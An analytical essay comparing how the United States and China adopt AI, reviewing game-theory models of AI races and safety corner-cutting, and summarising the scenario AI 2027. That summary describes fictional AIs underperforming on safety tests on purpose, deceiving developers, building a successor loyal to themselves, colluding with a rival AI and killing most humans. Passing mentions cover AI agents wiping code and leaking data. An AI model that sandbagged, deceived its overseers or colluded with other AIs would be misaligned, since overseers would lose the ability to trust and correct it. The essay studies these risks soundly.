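For China to match the United States, Microsoft's data would have to miss about 42 percent of Chinese users. An official Chinese count implies an even larger error. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body that surveys internet use, reported 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5 percent of the whole population. This is more than three times the number CSIS derived from Microsoft's data for the same half-year.

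The United States is probably ahead of China in the share of people who use AI, because Microsoft puts it ahead using the same method for both countries, but I wouldn't put much weight on the size of the gap. China's official figure of 36.5 percent is higher than Microsoft's American figure, but the two aren't comparable, because the Chinese centre asks people what they use, while Microsoft infers it from their devices. Asking Americans might raise the American figure too.

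A high rank in consumer use may not mean much for the economy. South Korea rose from 25th to 18th in the second half of 2025, and its share of users had reached 40.6 percent by the second quarter of 2026, according to IT之家. Microsoft attributes the rise partly to government policy, models that were better at Korean, and a craze for turning photographs into cartoons in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. Some of the people who made these cartoons went on to use AI for other things, but Microsoft counted all of them as users as soon as they made one.

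### Offices

In McKinsey's results, whether Greater China or North America leads depends on the kind of use. CSIS reports that 25 percent of respondents in Greater China use AI regularly for work, compared with 15 percent in North America, but 42 percent of North American respondents use it both at work and in private life, compared with 31 percent in Greater China.

The two answers add up to 56 percent for Greater China and 57 percent for North America, which match the overall figures in the table. The 25 and 15 percent therefore seem to be people who use AI only for work. If we include those who also use it at home, the two regions are nearly tied.

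SAS's results show a clearer difference between using AI and fully implementing it. Generative AI was used by 83 percent of Chinese organisations and 65 percent of American ones, but a slightly larger share of American organisations had fully implemented it. An American organisation that used it was therefore at least 28 percent more likely than a Chinese one to have implemented it fully (83/65 = 1.28). This fits Ding's worry about superficial adoption in China. But managers can interpret "fully" differently, and some might reasonably count giving every employee a chatbot licence as full implementation.

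A stricter question can also make a country's AI use look much lower. In the summer of 2025, the US Census Bureau asked American businesses whether they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. Between 9 and 10 percent said yes. The Bureau's survey includes very small firms, and its question doesn't cover uses such as a manager writing a job advertisement with a chatbot. Comparing this figure with SAS's 83 percent for China would make America look far behind, even though SAS's own figure for America was 65 percent.

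In a European Central Bank survey, the share of firms counted as AI users fell sharply as the definition of use became stricter. CFR reports that in late 2025, the bank asked more than 5,000 firms how much they used AI. About 71 percent used it at least occasionally, 38 percent moderately or more, and only 7 percent significantly.

With a drop this steep, two countries could easily change places. In the example below, the percentages in the first row are from SAS and those in the other two rows are invented. Each row includes the firms in the rows below it.

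| Out of 1,000 firms of equal size | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Have tried AI | 830 | 650 |
| Use it every week | 400 | 400 |
| Have rebuilt a process around it | 60 | 130 |

A leads on the first question, ties with B on the second and trails on the third. Suppose that trying AI does nothing for a firm's productivity, weekly use raises it by 1 percent and rebuilding a process raises it by 10 percent. A then gains 0.94 percent overall and B gains 1.57 percent, about two-thirds more, even though fewer firms in B use AI.

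The European Central Bank found that larger firms used AI more, so a survey that reaches mostly large firms will exaggerate a country's adoption. If it reaches larger firms in China than in America, the comparison will favour China. Chinese managers may also have reason to overstate their use of AI now that Beijing has set official targets for it.

Cloud computing may be a better guide, because many firms get their AI through the cloud and it is harder to exaggerate a subscription than an opinion. Ding reported that over 85 percent of American firms used the cloud in 2018, more than double the Chinese rate. The recent estimate that Schaefer cited, about 60 percent for America and 28 percent for China, probably counts something different, but it also shows a gap of roughly two to one. This part of China's diffusion deficit has apparently lasted, and it is the best reason to think American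 offices are in a stronger position, even if they aren't yet using AI more.

Some American offices use Chinese AI models. CSIS argues that this makes America's own ability to spread AI look better than it is, because part of the success depends on cheap Chinese models. But if Washington's goal is productivity, the United States gains when a Chinese model saves time in an American office, and its only loss is in market share.

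### Factories

In 2023 Ding testified that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt industrial robots, among other technologies, citing Chinese reports from 2019 and 2020. The claim about robots is now out of date. By 2024, China had more than five times as many factory robots as the United States and was installing them more than eight times as fast.

China's lead is much smaller after adjusting for population. China had about 16 percent more robots per working-age person, based on the populations implied by CSIS's figures. It also employs a larger share of its people in manufacturing, so a comparison per factory worker would be less favourable to it.

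More importantly, most of these robots are not evidence of AI use. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2026) notes that traditional industrial robots use limited AI. A robot arm can weld the same seam on every car door for years without learning anything. The foundation expects industrial robots to rely much more on AI in the near future. Chinese factories would then have an advantage because they already have engineers who know how to organise a production line around robots, though some factories would still have to replace their old machines.

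In August 2026, RAND published a dataset of 1,181 Chinese and American companies that develop AI, not companies that use it. It is sometimes cited as evidence that China already uses more AI in the physical world, as in the newsletter *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). In both countries, only about a fifth of the companies build foundation models, the general models that other products rely on. The rest mostly make products for particular tasks or industries. American developers are more concentrated in software, healthcare, scientific research and cybersecurity, while Chinese developers are more involved in robotics, self-driving vehicles, manufacturing, transport and energy.

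Developers tend to go where they expect customers, so RAND's finding is some evidence of demand from Chinese factories. It can't show how many factories bought anything, because a start-up with one pilot project and a supplier to 500 plants each count as one firm in the dataset. The evidence supports the claim that China is better prepared to use AI in factories, but it doesn't yet show that Chinese factories get more out of it than American ones do.

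### Government

Government use is the hardest to compare. American federal agencies publish inventories of their AI projects, but these list a trial with ten users alongside a system that handles thousands of cases a day. China has no comparable public list, and both countries keep much of their military use secret. The Chinese hospitals that announced they had integrated DeepSeek showed that press releases are a poor substitute. I don't think anyone can currently tell from public evidence which government uses AI more.

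### A better indicator

The share of factory power supplied by electric motors was a good measure of electricity adoption. A factory with electric lamps and a steam engine scored zero. Surveys that ask whether a firm "uses AI" are closer to counting factories with electric lamps, because a firm can answer yes even if it uses AI only for minor tasks.

No unit measures AI use the way horsepower measures engine power, but surveyors could ask firms what they would have to stop doing if their AI systems were switched off for a week. A firm whose staff would only write emails more slowly has adopted AI superficially, while an insurer that could no longer process claims has rebuilt an important part of its business around it. Surveyors would need to ask the same question in both countries, choose firms of every size, and weight the answers by each firm's share of the economy. They should also repeat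 the survey every year, since a country that starts behind may be catching up quickly.

Even this would measure dependence, and a company can depend on AI without benefiting much from it. It might be unable to process claims without an AI system that is no faster than its old staff were. To measure the benefit, surveyors would also have to record something like the hours of work per claim before and after the company adopted AI. Collecting this is tedious, which helps explain why so many surveyors only ask whether people use AI.

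Training may give an earlier warning than user counts. Firms in the European Central Bank's survey named a lack of AI skills as the main barrier to wider use, ahead of compatibility problems, as Ding's theory would predict. Ding recommended that the United States support community colleges and set up services that help small businesses adopt AI. It would be useful to compare how many people leave such programmes in each country able to install and maintain AI systems, provided that the United States and China tested them on the same tasks. Counting computer science graduates would not be adequate because it ignores how well they were taught, and Ding thinks such counts have led some analysts to overrate China.

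## How the prize changes the incentive to take risks

Testing an AI model before release and fixing the faults that the tests reveal both take time. A developer that skips some of this work gets ahead of its rivals, but it also makes an accident more likely, and a bad enough accident would harm the rivals too. The temptation to skip it depends on how much being ahead is worth. Several researchers have used game theory to study this choice, and in nearly all of their games a lot depends on the gap between what the winner and the loser get. That gap is enormous if the first frontier model decides everything, but small if the loser can soon use much the same technology.

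### Skipping safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

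A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety level slightly becomes a little more likely to beat its rivals, which matters more to it the more it dislikes them. But if it would have won anyway, it has made its own AI more dangerous for nothing. The two effects balance when

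safety level = µ / (enmity × number of teams)

or at 1, if the formula gives more than 1. A high µ makes teams careful because skill then decides the race, and skipping precautions gains little.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
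|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make this race more dangerous and, more surprisingly, so can more information. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that can see a rival close behind therefore cuts its precautions, which it might not have done if it knew nothing about capabilities. American and Chinese developers can follow most of each other's progress through published benchmark scores, so they are probably closest to the bottom row.

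Armstrong and colleagues leave out levels of enmity (e) above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Teams that hated each other that much would take even fewer precautions than the same number of teams at e = 1. A government that feared human extinction much more than defeat would have a low e and would take more precautions.

### When both sides would rather hold back

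*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the beliefs behind a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. Those beliefs are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If both are true, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. If the developers lose control of a system that can defeat any army, their own country is in mortal danger. If they keep control, the few people in charge can dominate their fellow citizens as easily as foreigners.

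Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side wants to race only if it expects the other to. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table lists the last two figures in the opposite order to the usual convention, but only this reading fits their argument.)

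With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that chance would have to be more than one in two. The more a government fears the race itself, the less confident it needs to be that its rival will hold back.

The result depends on a lone racer getting a payoff of 2 rather than, say, 12. Officials who were confident of controlling superintelligence and surviving any attack would assign a higher payoff, which would put them back in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which even a worried government races. It sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds, but it would stop if it could reduce the chance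 of China building superintelligence to below 10 percent.

Their argument applies only to a sudden leap in military power. They expect rivals to keep up by developing and adopting AI themselves if it spreads gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did. Winning the race would then bring no decisive advantage.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show how much the loser's prospects matter. In their game, the first country to build AGI gets A, and the second gets B from adopting it. If either country has rushed, both pay a cost c. A cautious country facing one that rushes still has a chance x of being first. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

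(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose x is 0.2, A is 100 and c is 20. If the loser gets nothing, the left side is 30, so both countries rush. If the loser can adopt the technology and get 50, the left side falls to 15. Mutual caution then becomes stable because losing is less bad, even though the danger is the same.

Abraham and colleagues then extend the race to many rounds, each with some return on AI investment. Caution is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful development earns more than rushing in the meantime. A government that earns a lot from today's AI therefore has a reason to be cautious, provided that rushing would reduce those earnings.

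Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a country's own interest. Each of two states either races, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its work completely safe. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they let a catastrophe cost more than winning is worth. They get four possible worlds:

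- In Safe Harmony, catastrophe is so costly that each state pauses whatever the other does.
- In Trust, each pauses if it expects the other to.
- In Preemption, both race.
- In Subversion, the state in front pauses while the one behind races.

When two equal rivals compete for a winner-take-all prize and speed strongly affects who wins, the formulas make a mutual pause stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the loser still gets 30 percent of the prize when the race ends without a catastrophe, this threshold falls to 0.8. The threshold for a state to pause while its rival races is much higher, at about 8.9 if the winner takes everything.

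A clear lead can give the two states different incentives. Suppose one state would win 88 percent of the time if both behaved alike. If the harm from a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times the value of the prize, the leader pauses and the follower races, hoping to overtake it. An American lead could therefore make the United States more careful and China less so.

Roussel and colleagues describe a pause as a moratorium, but in their game a state that pauses can still win, and if it does, its superintelligence is perfectly safe. Real governments would have to consider that a pause might end with the safety problem unsolved. They would also have to agree on roughly how bad a catastrophe would be, which is a known number in the game.

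### A worked example

A simpler game separates whether rivals can divide a prize from how much a small lead is worth, two features that people often confuse. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of real danger.

Two rivals choose how many corners to cut, c1 and c2, each between 0 (none) and 1 (all of them). Disaster strikes with probability k × (c1 + c2) and leaves both with nothing. Otherwise they divide a prize V, and side 1 gets

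share = (1 + c1)^r / [(1 + c1)^r + (1 + c2)^r]

The exponent r measures how strongly the contest rewards a small lead. Let k be 0.25, so that the risk is 50 percent if both sides cut every corner. Each side keeps cutting until a little more would reduce its chance of surviving by the same percentage as it would increase its share. Since the rivals are identical, they end up at the same level:

c = (2r − 1) / (r + 1)

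| Reward for small leads | Share from cutting every corner against a careful rival | Corner-cutting in equilibrium | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 59% | 0 | 0% |
| r = 1 | 67% | 0.5 | 25% |
| r = 2 | 80% | 1 | 50% |
| r = 2, and each side also has existing wealth equal to V | 80% | 0.2 | 10% |

In every row, each side gets half of whatever survives, so neither gains anything by cutting corners. At r = 2 without existing wealth, each can expect a quarter of V, when it could have had half by being careful.

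The rivals divide the prize in all four rows, yet the risk ranges from nothing to 50 percent. A risk-neutral player, who cares only about the average result, values 80 percent of a prize and an 80 percent chance of all of it equally, so the table would be the same if one side won everything with a probability equal to its share. According to *Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, winner-take-all and shared-prize contests have the same equilibrium in theory, but people in experiments put in more effort when the winner takes everything. Being able to share a prize may therefore calm a race a little, but much less than a lower r would.

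Existing wealth discourages risk-taking because a disaster would destroy it too. If existing wealth is 1.5 times the prize, V, the risk at r = 2 falls to zero. Without existing wealth, the size of the prize makes no difference, because a larger V raises the gain from cutting corners and the loss from disaster in the same proportion. Promises of great wealth from AI are therefore dangerous mainly when they make what people already have seem small.

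If AI speeds up AI research, r could be high for the first frontier model, because a lead of a few months might grow to several years. For domestic use, r is probably low. A hospital that adopts a good system in March rather than June gets three more months of benefit, and hospitals in a rival country lose nothing. Use abroad is harder to classify. If a ministry will keep the first cloud system it installs for 20 years, arriving slightly earlier is worth a lot, so companies competing to supply it may rush even though the world market is easy to divide.

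### Whether a shared catastrophe deters anyone

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disputes the idea that having more to lose makes a race safer. Tan studies two players who each decide when to deploy AGI. If the first to deploy causes a catastrophe, the second suffers just as much. The harm from a catastrophe therefore cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. A player may deploy even when the expected result is negative, because letting the rival deploy first looks worse. Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region" and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

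The worked example gives a different answer because each side's corner-cutting adds to the danger separately. A side that becomes more careful makes disaster less likely even if its rival stays reckless. If the danger instead depended only on the more reckless side, being careful against a rival that was already cutting every corner would give up part of the prize without making anyone safer. Both sides cutting every corner would then be an equilibrium however wealthy they were. With enough wealth, both being careful would also be an equilibrium, so the rivals would be in a trust dilemma.

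Fear of catastrophe may therefore be more useful before a race than during one. In Abraham and colleagues' game, a country that knows its rival is rushing always rushes too, because it will bear the shared cost anyway. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a similar turning point for two firms whose AI has exceeded a steadily rising safety threshold. If the firms are equally advanced and only slightly above the threshold, they both pause, but if they are far above it, they race.

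Tan proposes two remedies. One is to make whoever deploys unsafe AI privately liable, so that the cost no longer falls equally on both players. But a court can't collect damages after human extinction, so the threat of liability has to deter unsafe deployment beforehand. The other is to narrow the gap between winning and losing by guaranteeing the loser part of the winner's gains. A divisible prize doesn't narrow that gap by itself.

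### How much of the danger comes from competition

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three companies that begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan estimates that competing companies would get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1 percent chance of catastrophe.

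The companies hurry mainly because each wants to beat the others to a commercial prize, and because each bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates. Gan finds that removing the contest for the prize before removing the other cause would close more than 90 percent of the gap between the two risks. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

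These figures depend heavily on their inputs. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then sets competition at the intensity that would make companies race at that speed, so the calculation can't show that real companies compete that fiercely. Still, safety research may be a poor substitute for a slower pace. In Gan's calculation, requiring every company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety research would lower the risk only from 75 to 53.6 percent. For the same reason, Gan doubts that the audits in the White House accord of September 2026 would slow the race.

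Gan also considers what would happen if every company published its research findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, and each company's discoveries would speed up everyone, so each would bear all of the danger it added. Even without a common rule, the companies would slow down to the pace it would set. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, so the effect would be weaker.

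### Being overtaken, going to war and losing control

Most of these games reduce everything that can go wrong to one number. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes three dangers: a rival may win, the race may start a war, and humanity may lose control of the AI.

An AI race could lead to war even if no one builds superintelligence. AI capabilities are harder to measure than missile stockpiles, so both sides in a crisis might expect to win. A government that feared losing its nuclear deterrent might also hand launch decisions to a machine. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system for automating retaliation. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a nuclear power would start a war over a technology many leaders still regard as science fiction, but they think this could change if one side's AI were visibly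 and rapidly improving itself.

Racing makes losing control more likely because it takes time and staff away from safety research and encourages secrecy. The least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could afford a frontier model today, so there are far fewer serious competitors.

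The first two dangers depend heavily on what people think the prize is. A government that wants AI mainly for its factories and hospitals has less reason to fear being second, and less reason to bomb a data centre. The third danger depends on it less, because even a company with no rivals can lose control of an AI system it built.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its own chip controls. But if American officials keep insisting that there is a race, Beijing may decide it has to join, because in a trust dilemma a false belief that the other side is racing is enough to start a race.

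### The risks of an adoption race

Competing to use AI more widely is also dangerous because companies may deploy systems before they understand them. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), gives examples such as AI agents that wiped companies' code and leaked sensitive information. It cites a Deloitte survey of firms already using AI, in which almost a quarter used agents at least moderately but only one in five had a mature system for governing them.

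Many such mistakes harm whoever makes them. A firm that loses its code to a careless agent pays for the repairs and will probably be more careful next time. This is roughly the private liability that Tan wants for AGI, and it gives firms a reason for caution that a shared catastrophe may not. That reason is weaker when the damage falls on other people, such as a hospital's patients or an electricity company's customers.

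Critical services are also connected to one another. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems where parts interact in complicated ways and there is little time to correct errors. AI agents act quickly and often work in such systems, so a human supervisor may notice a fault only after it has spread.

Widespread use of the same model can make AI failures harder to recover from. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1 percent chance of a dangerous AI failure in a given year. If the failures are unrelated, about ten hospitals will have one, and their neighbours can take some of their patients. If all 1,000 use the same model and the danger comes from a single hidden flaw, there is a 1 percent chance that they all fail together. The average number of failures is the same, but in a shared failure none of the hospitals can take another's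 patients. Official adoption targets can add to the problem if they reward managers for installing AI but not for keeping a backup.

Jackson argues that good risk management can also win the race, because what counts is the benefit left after subtracting accident costs. In his example, a country that adopts advanced AI later but has 5 percent lower accident costs eventually overtakes the leader. This happens quickly only if accidents are very expensive. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and the follower starts three years late. The follower overtakes the leader after about six years if accidents cost the leader 95 a year, but after more than two centuries if they cost 20. Governments therefore can't rely on competition alone to make adoption safe while most accidents are cheap.

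Open weights create a more lasting danger. A company that discovers a serious flaw in a closed model can withdraw or repair the model for every customer at once. If it has published the weights, it can release a corrected version but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Some users won't hear about the flaw, and others may prefer the old version because they have removed its safeguards. Models that other developers have built on the flawed one may inherit the flaw.

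A company competing for users has a reason to publish its model's weights early, before developers settle on another model. It could instead sell access for a few months and publish the weights later, so that customers find some of the flaws while it can still withdraw the model. But a rival that publishes sooner might win those developers.

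## How the prize changes race and cooperation endings

Game theorists reduce a race to a few choices and payoffs. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues instead describe one race month by month, with two endings that branch from a single vote. They wrote it as a forecast and don't recommend either ending, though they think slowing down is the better choice.

In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain trains AI mainly to speed up AI research. China's leader has long preferred manufacturing to software, but in mid-2026 he commits to a national AI project under a company called DeepCent. In February 2027, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's second-generation model, Agent-2. By August, AI multiplies the speed of OpenBrain's search for better methods by 25 and China's by 10, and China is two months behind.

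In September, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. For example, it gets better at some safety tasks when they add random noise to it, which suggests it had been doing them badly on purpose. The researchers want to stop using it until they understand what is going on. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of executives and officials votes six to four in both endings, against the researchers in the race ending and for them in the other.

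### The two endings

If the committee votes to continue, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. China falls three months behind and offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees.

In 2028, Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AI makes the same case about America in Beijing. Both countries create special economic zones, where AI plans the factories and officials waive the usual rules. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029, the two governments agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, but the treaty is really a bargain between the AIs. Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

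If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, catches Agent-4 lying and shuts it down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is easier to monitor but speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. OpenBrain loses its lead. The President then has the other big American AI companies sell OpenBrain most of their compute, which raises its share of the world total from 20 to 50 percent, five times DeepCent's. In December 2027, diplomats consider a treaty with China, but neither government is convinced it could catch the other cheating, so they do nothing.

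OpenBrain is ahead again by February 2028. Its AI tells the President that he can hold back, race hard or make a deal, and he chooses to race hard. Another robot build-up follows. In July, DeepCent's AI, which has been deceiving its makers, secretly offers to betray China in a deal with OpenBrain's AI, which is loyal to the Americans. The two AIs design a treaty that seems to give both countries nearly everything they want. In 2030, AI systems help Chinese protesters overthrow their government, and the United States ends up controlling a world government.

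The slowdown ending therefore contains little cooperation between governments. One country slows down for a few months on its own, then goes back to racing. The treaty comes only after superintelligence has arrived, and one of the AIs that negotiate it is betraying its own side.

### What the endings assume about the prize

In both endings, American leaders believe that the first country to build superintelligence will control the future. In the race ending, the committee is afraid to give up a two-month lead, while in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain can give up its lead because it has enough compute to win it back.

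However, superintelligence alone doesn't defeat the other country. In the race ending, America has it by the end of 2027, yet in 2029 both countries are still heavily armed and would rather make a deal than fight. The leader has to turn its better AI into robots and weapons before it can win, and the follower is building them too.

How much a lead is worth then depends on how fast the robot economy grows. If two countries start with equal industries and grow at the same rate, the ratio between them is:

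leader's industry ÷ follower's industry = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

In *AI 2027*, the zones double in size in about a year if they don't trade with the rest of the economy. One reason is that a car factory already makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. The human economy takes about 20 years to double, while a very advanced robot economy might take weeks.

| Time the robot economy takes to double | Leader's advantage from a three-month lead |
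|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.9 percent more industry |
| 1 year | 19 percent more |
| 3 months | Twice as much |
| 1 month | Eight times as much |

At the scenario's pace, a country that started with twice as much industry could cancel out a one-year lead in AI. China might have such a head start because it has many more factory robots. But the formula measures only quantity. A leader whose AI has done decades of design work in a few months might win with fewer but much better weapons.

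*AI 2027* thus also includes a very fast race for wide use. Its special economic zones exist to remove the delays that slowed the spread of electricity.

### Three changed assumptions

Changing what the prize depends on removes some of the scenario's events and makes others more likely:

| Event | If catch-up is easy | If diffusion is slow | If compute decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 for fear of China | Less likely | Less likely | Hard to justify |
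| An AI deceives its developers | Survives, and may spread | Survives | Survives |
| China considers war | Less likely | Less likely | More likely |
| Factories make a million robots a month | Survives | Drops out | Survives |
| Governments agree on a treaty | Needs more countries | Has more time | Is easier to check |

If rivals can match any advance within weeks, America can't expect to stay ahead, so "we are winning" is a poor reason to refuse China's offer. OpenBrain could also stop for two months and later copy whatever DeepCent had discovered. But if only OpenBrain stopped, it would do less for safety, because several other developers could soon build their own Agent-5. Some might copy Agent-4 along with its hidden aims.

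Safety methods would spread as well. In the slowdown ending, China's leaders choose a safety strategy partly out of wishful thinking and get an AI that betrays them. If DeepCent could copy the method that made OpenBrain's AI trustworthy, its AI would probably be loyal too. The secret bargain and the coup in China would then not happen, and the treaty would have to be a real compromise between the two governments.

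Slow diffusion changes less than one might expect. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, separates two kinds of delay in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. A shortage of compute can hold back AI, while regulations and the time it takes to build factories hold back its effects on the economy. Delays in building factories don't stop an AI from improving inside a data centre, so Agent-5 would still arrive in late 2027 and could carry out cyberattacks and win over politicians with good advice.

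The robot armies would take many more years, though, and the takeover would probably have to wait for them, because an AI that killed everyone in 2030 would still need something to run the power stations. That would give people longer to discover that the AI was deceiving them. China would also have less reason to go to war over a few months' lead, because America couldn't quickly turn that lead into an army.

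If computing power decides the race, the argument for keeping Agent-4 running fails. OpenBrain and the other American companies have seven times as much compute as China, so America could stop for months and still expect to win. Stolen weights would also help China less, since it could run fewer copies than the American companies could.

China, however, would be more desperate, because it could no longer hope to catch up through clever research or spying. It would have to get more chips or deprive America of them. In the scenario, Taiwan's TSMC makes more than 80 percent of America's AI chips, and Chinese hawks urge action against the island. The Pentagon, too, has a plan to attack Chinese data centres. Compute would at least give governments something to negotiate about, since inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can judge how capable a secret model is.

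An AI deceives its developers whichever of the three prizes they are racing for, because the deception comes from how they trained it. A different prize could still give them time to notice.

### Eight worlds and eight scenarios

Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman describe eight possible worlds in their Foreign Affairs essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The worlds combine the two possible answers to each of three questions: whether AI will become superintelligent or its abilities will stay bounded, whether breakthroughs are easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Sullivan and Feldman don't try to predict which answers are right.

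They think confident advice about AI usually depends on unstated answers to these questions. People who prioritize frontier innovation assume that breakthroughs build on one another and are hard to copy. Those who want to spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite.

The questions in the table below are Sullivan and Feldman's, but the outcomes are inferences from the evidence on leads, compute and diffusion.

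| | China is racing to the frontier | China is not racing |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, hard to copy | A short lead may decide everything | America could slow down without being overtaken |
| Superintelligence, easy to copy | Both countries get it at nearly the same time, so neither can make itself safe alone | China follows, so an American slowdown may slow both |
| Bounded AI, hard to copy | The leader gets a lasting but limited advantage | America sells better models while China makes wide use of weaker ones |
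| Bounded AI, easy to copy | Both spend heavily on a lead that doesn't last | The country that uses AI best gains most |

*AI 2027* takes place mostly in the top left world. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance of superintelligence, a 40 percent chance that the leader would be hard to copy and a 50 percent chance that China would race might give that world a probability of 10 percent (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5). But these chances affect one another. If superintelligence seems close, China has more reason to race, and AI that speeds up its own improvement may make the leader harder to copy. If superintelligence raised the chance of China racing to 80 percent and the chance of the leader being hard to copy to 60 percent, the probability would be 24 percent (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6).

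The world can also change while a policy is in force. Midway through the scenario, China moves from the right column to the left when its leader gives up his preference for manufacturing. Sullivan and Feldman recommend choosing the most likely world as a base case, then checking how a policy would do in more dangerous ones. For example, large chip sales to China look sensible in the bottom right world but could be disastrous in the top left.

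RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) also has eight scenarios, but distinguishes them by who gains from general intelligence and how centralised its development is. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The New '90s", development is centralised and the United States is dominant. In "The Corked Bottle", the world stops developing general intelligence after a large-scale AI malfunction.

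A technology that is easy to copy is hard to centralise. But a technology can be hard for other countries to copy without being centralised, if several companies in one country know how to build it and nobody abroad does. RAND's scenarios are more useful for thinking about who controls general intelligence, while Sullivan and Feldman's worlds also cover a future in which it never leads to superintelligence.

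The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* leads to a world close to "The New '90s". The race ending is just as centralised, but neither country gains, because neither controls the AI it built. "The Corked Bottle" adds a possibility that Sullivan and Feldman's three questions don't directly capture: a bad enough accident could lead governments to stop, even if they had previously disagreed about the prize.

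### What a limit would cost each side

Suppose two governments consider a limit on training frontier models that would bind both of them. Leaving aside the accidents it might prevent, its cost to each is roughly:

cost = ordinary benefits delayed + stakes × (own chance of a decisive lead − rival's chance)

Suppose each country would lose 10 points of ordinary benefits by getting better models later. If neither government believes in a decisive lead, the limit is worthwhile if it prevents accidents that would do more than 10 points of harm.

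Now suppose that a decisive lead would give the winner 1,000 points and take 1,000 from the loser. America puts its own chance of getting that lead at 20 percent and China's at 5 percent. America would then lose 160 points by accepting the limit. If China agrees with those odds, it would gain 140, because the limit would mainly hold back America. In both endings of AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, China wants a mutual slowdown and America refuses. A country may therefore support limits only because it is behind.

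A government that mainly wants wide use could accept a limit for some time, because its hospitals and factories would still have years of work to do with existing models. But if the limit took effect just before AI could do whole jobs reliably, it might delay much of the economic benefit, and the 10 points would be far too low.

Competition for wide use could also make the limit harder to enforce. Every hospital that uses AI needs chips to run it, and a government could use many of the same chips to train a forbidden model. Suppose such a model needs 100 million chip-days. A country with 2 million chips could divert half of them and train it in 100 days. If the country's stock doubled every nine months, it would have 16 million chips after 27 months, and half of those could finish the training in 12.5 days. Inspectors who came once a month would probably catch the 100-day run but could easily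 miss the 12.5-day one.

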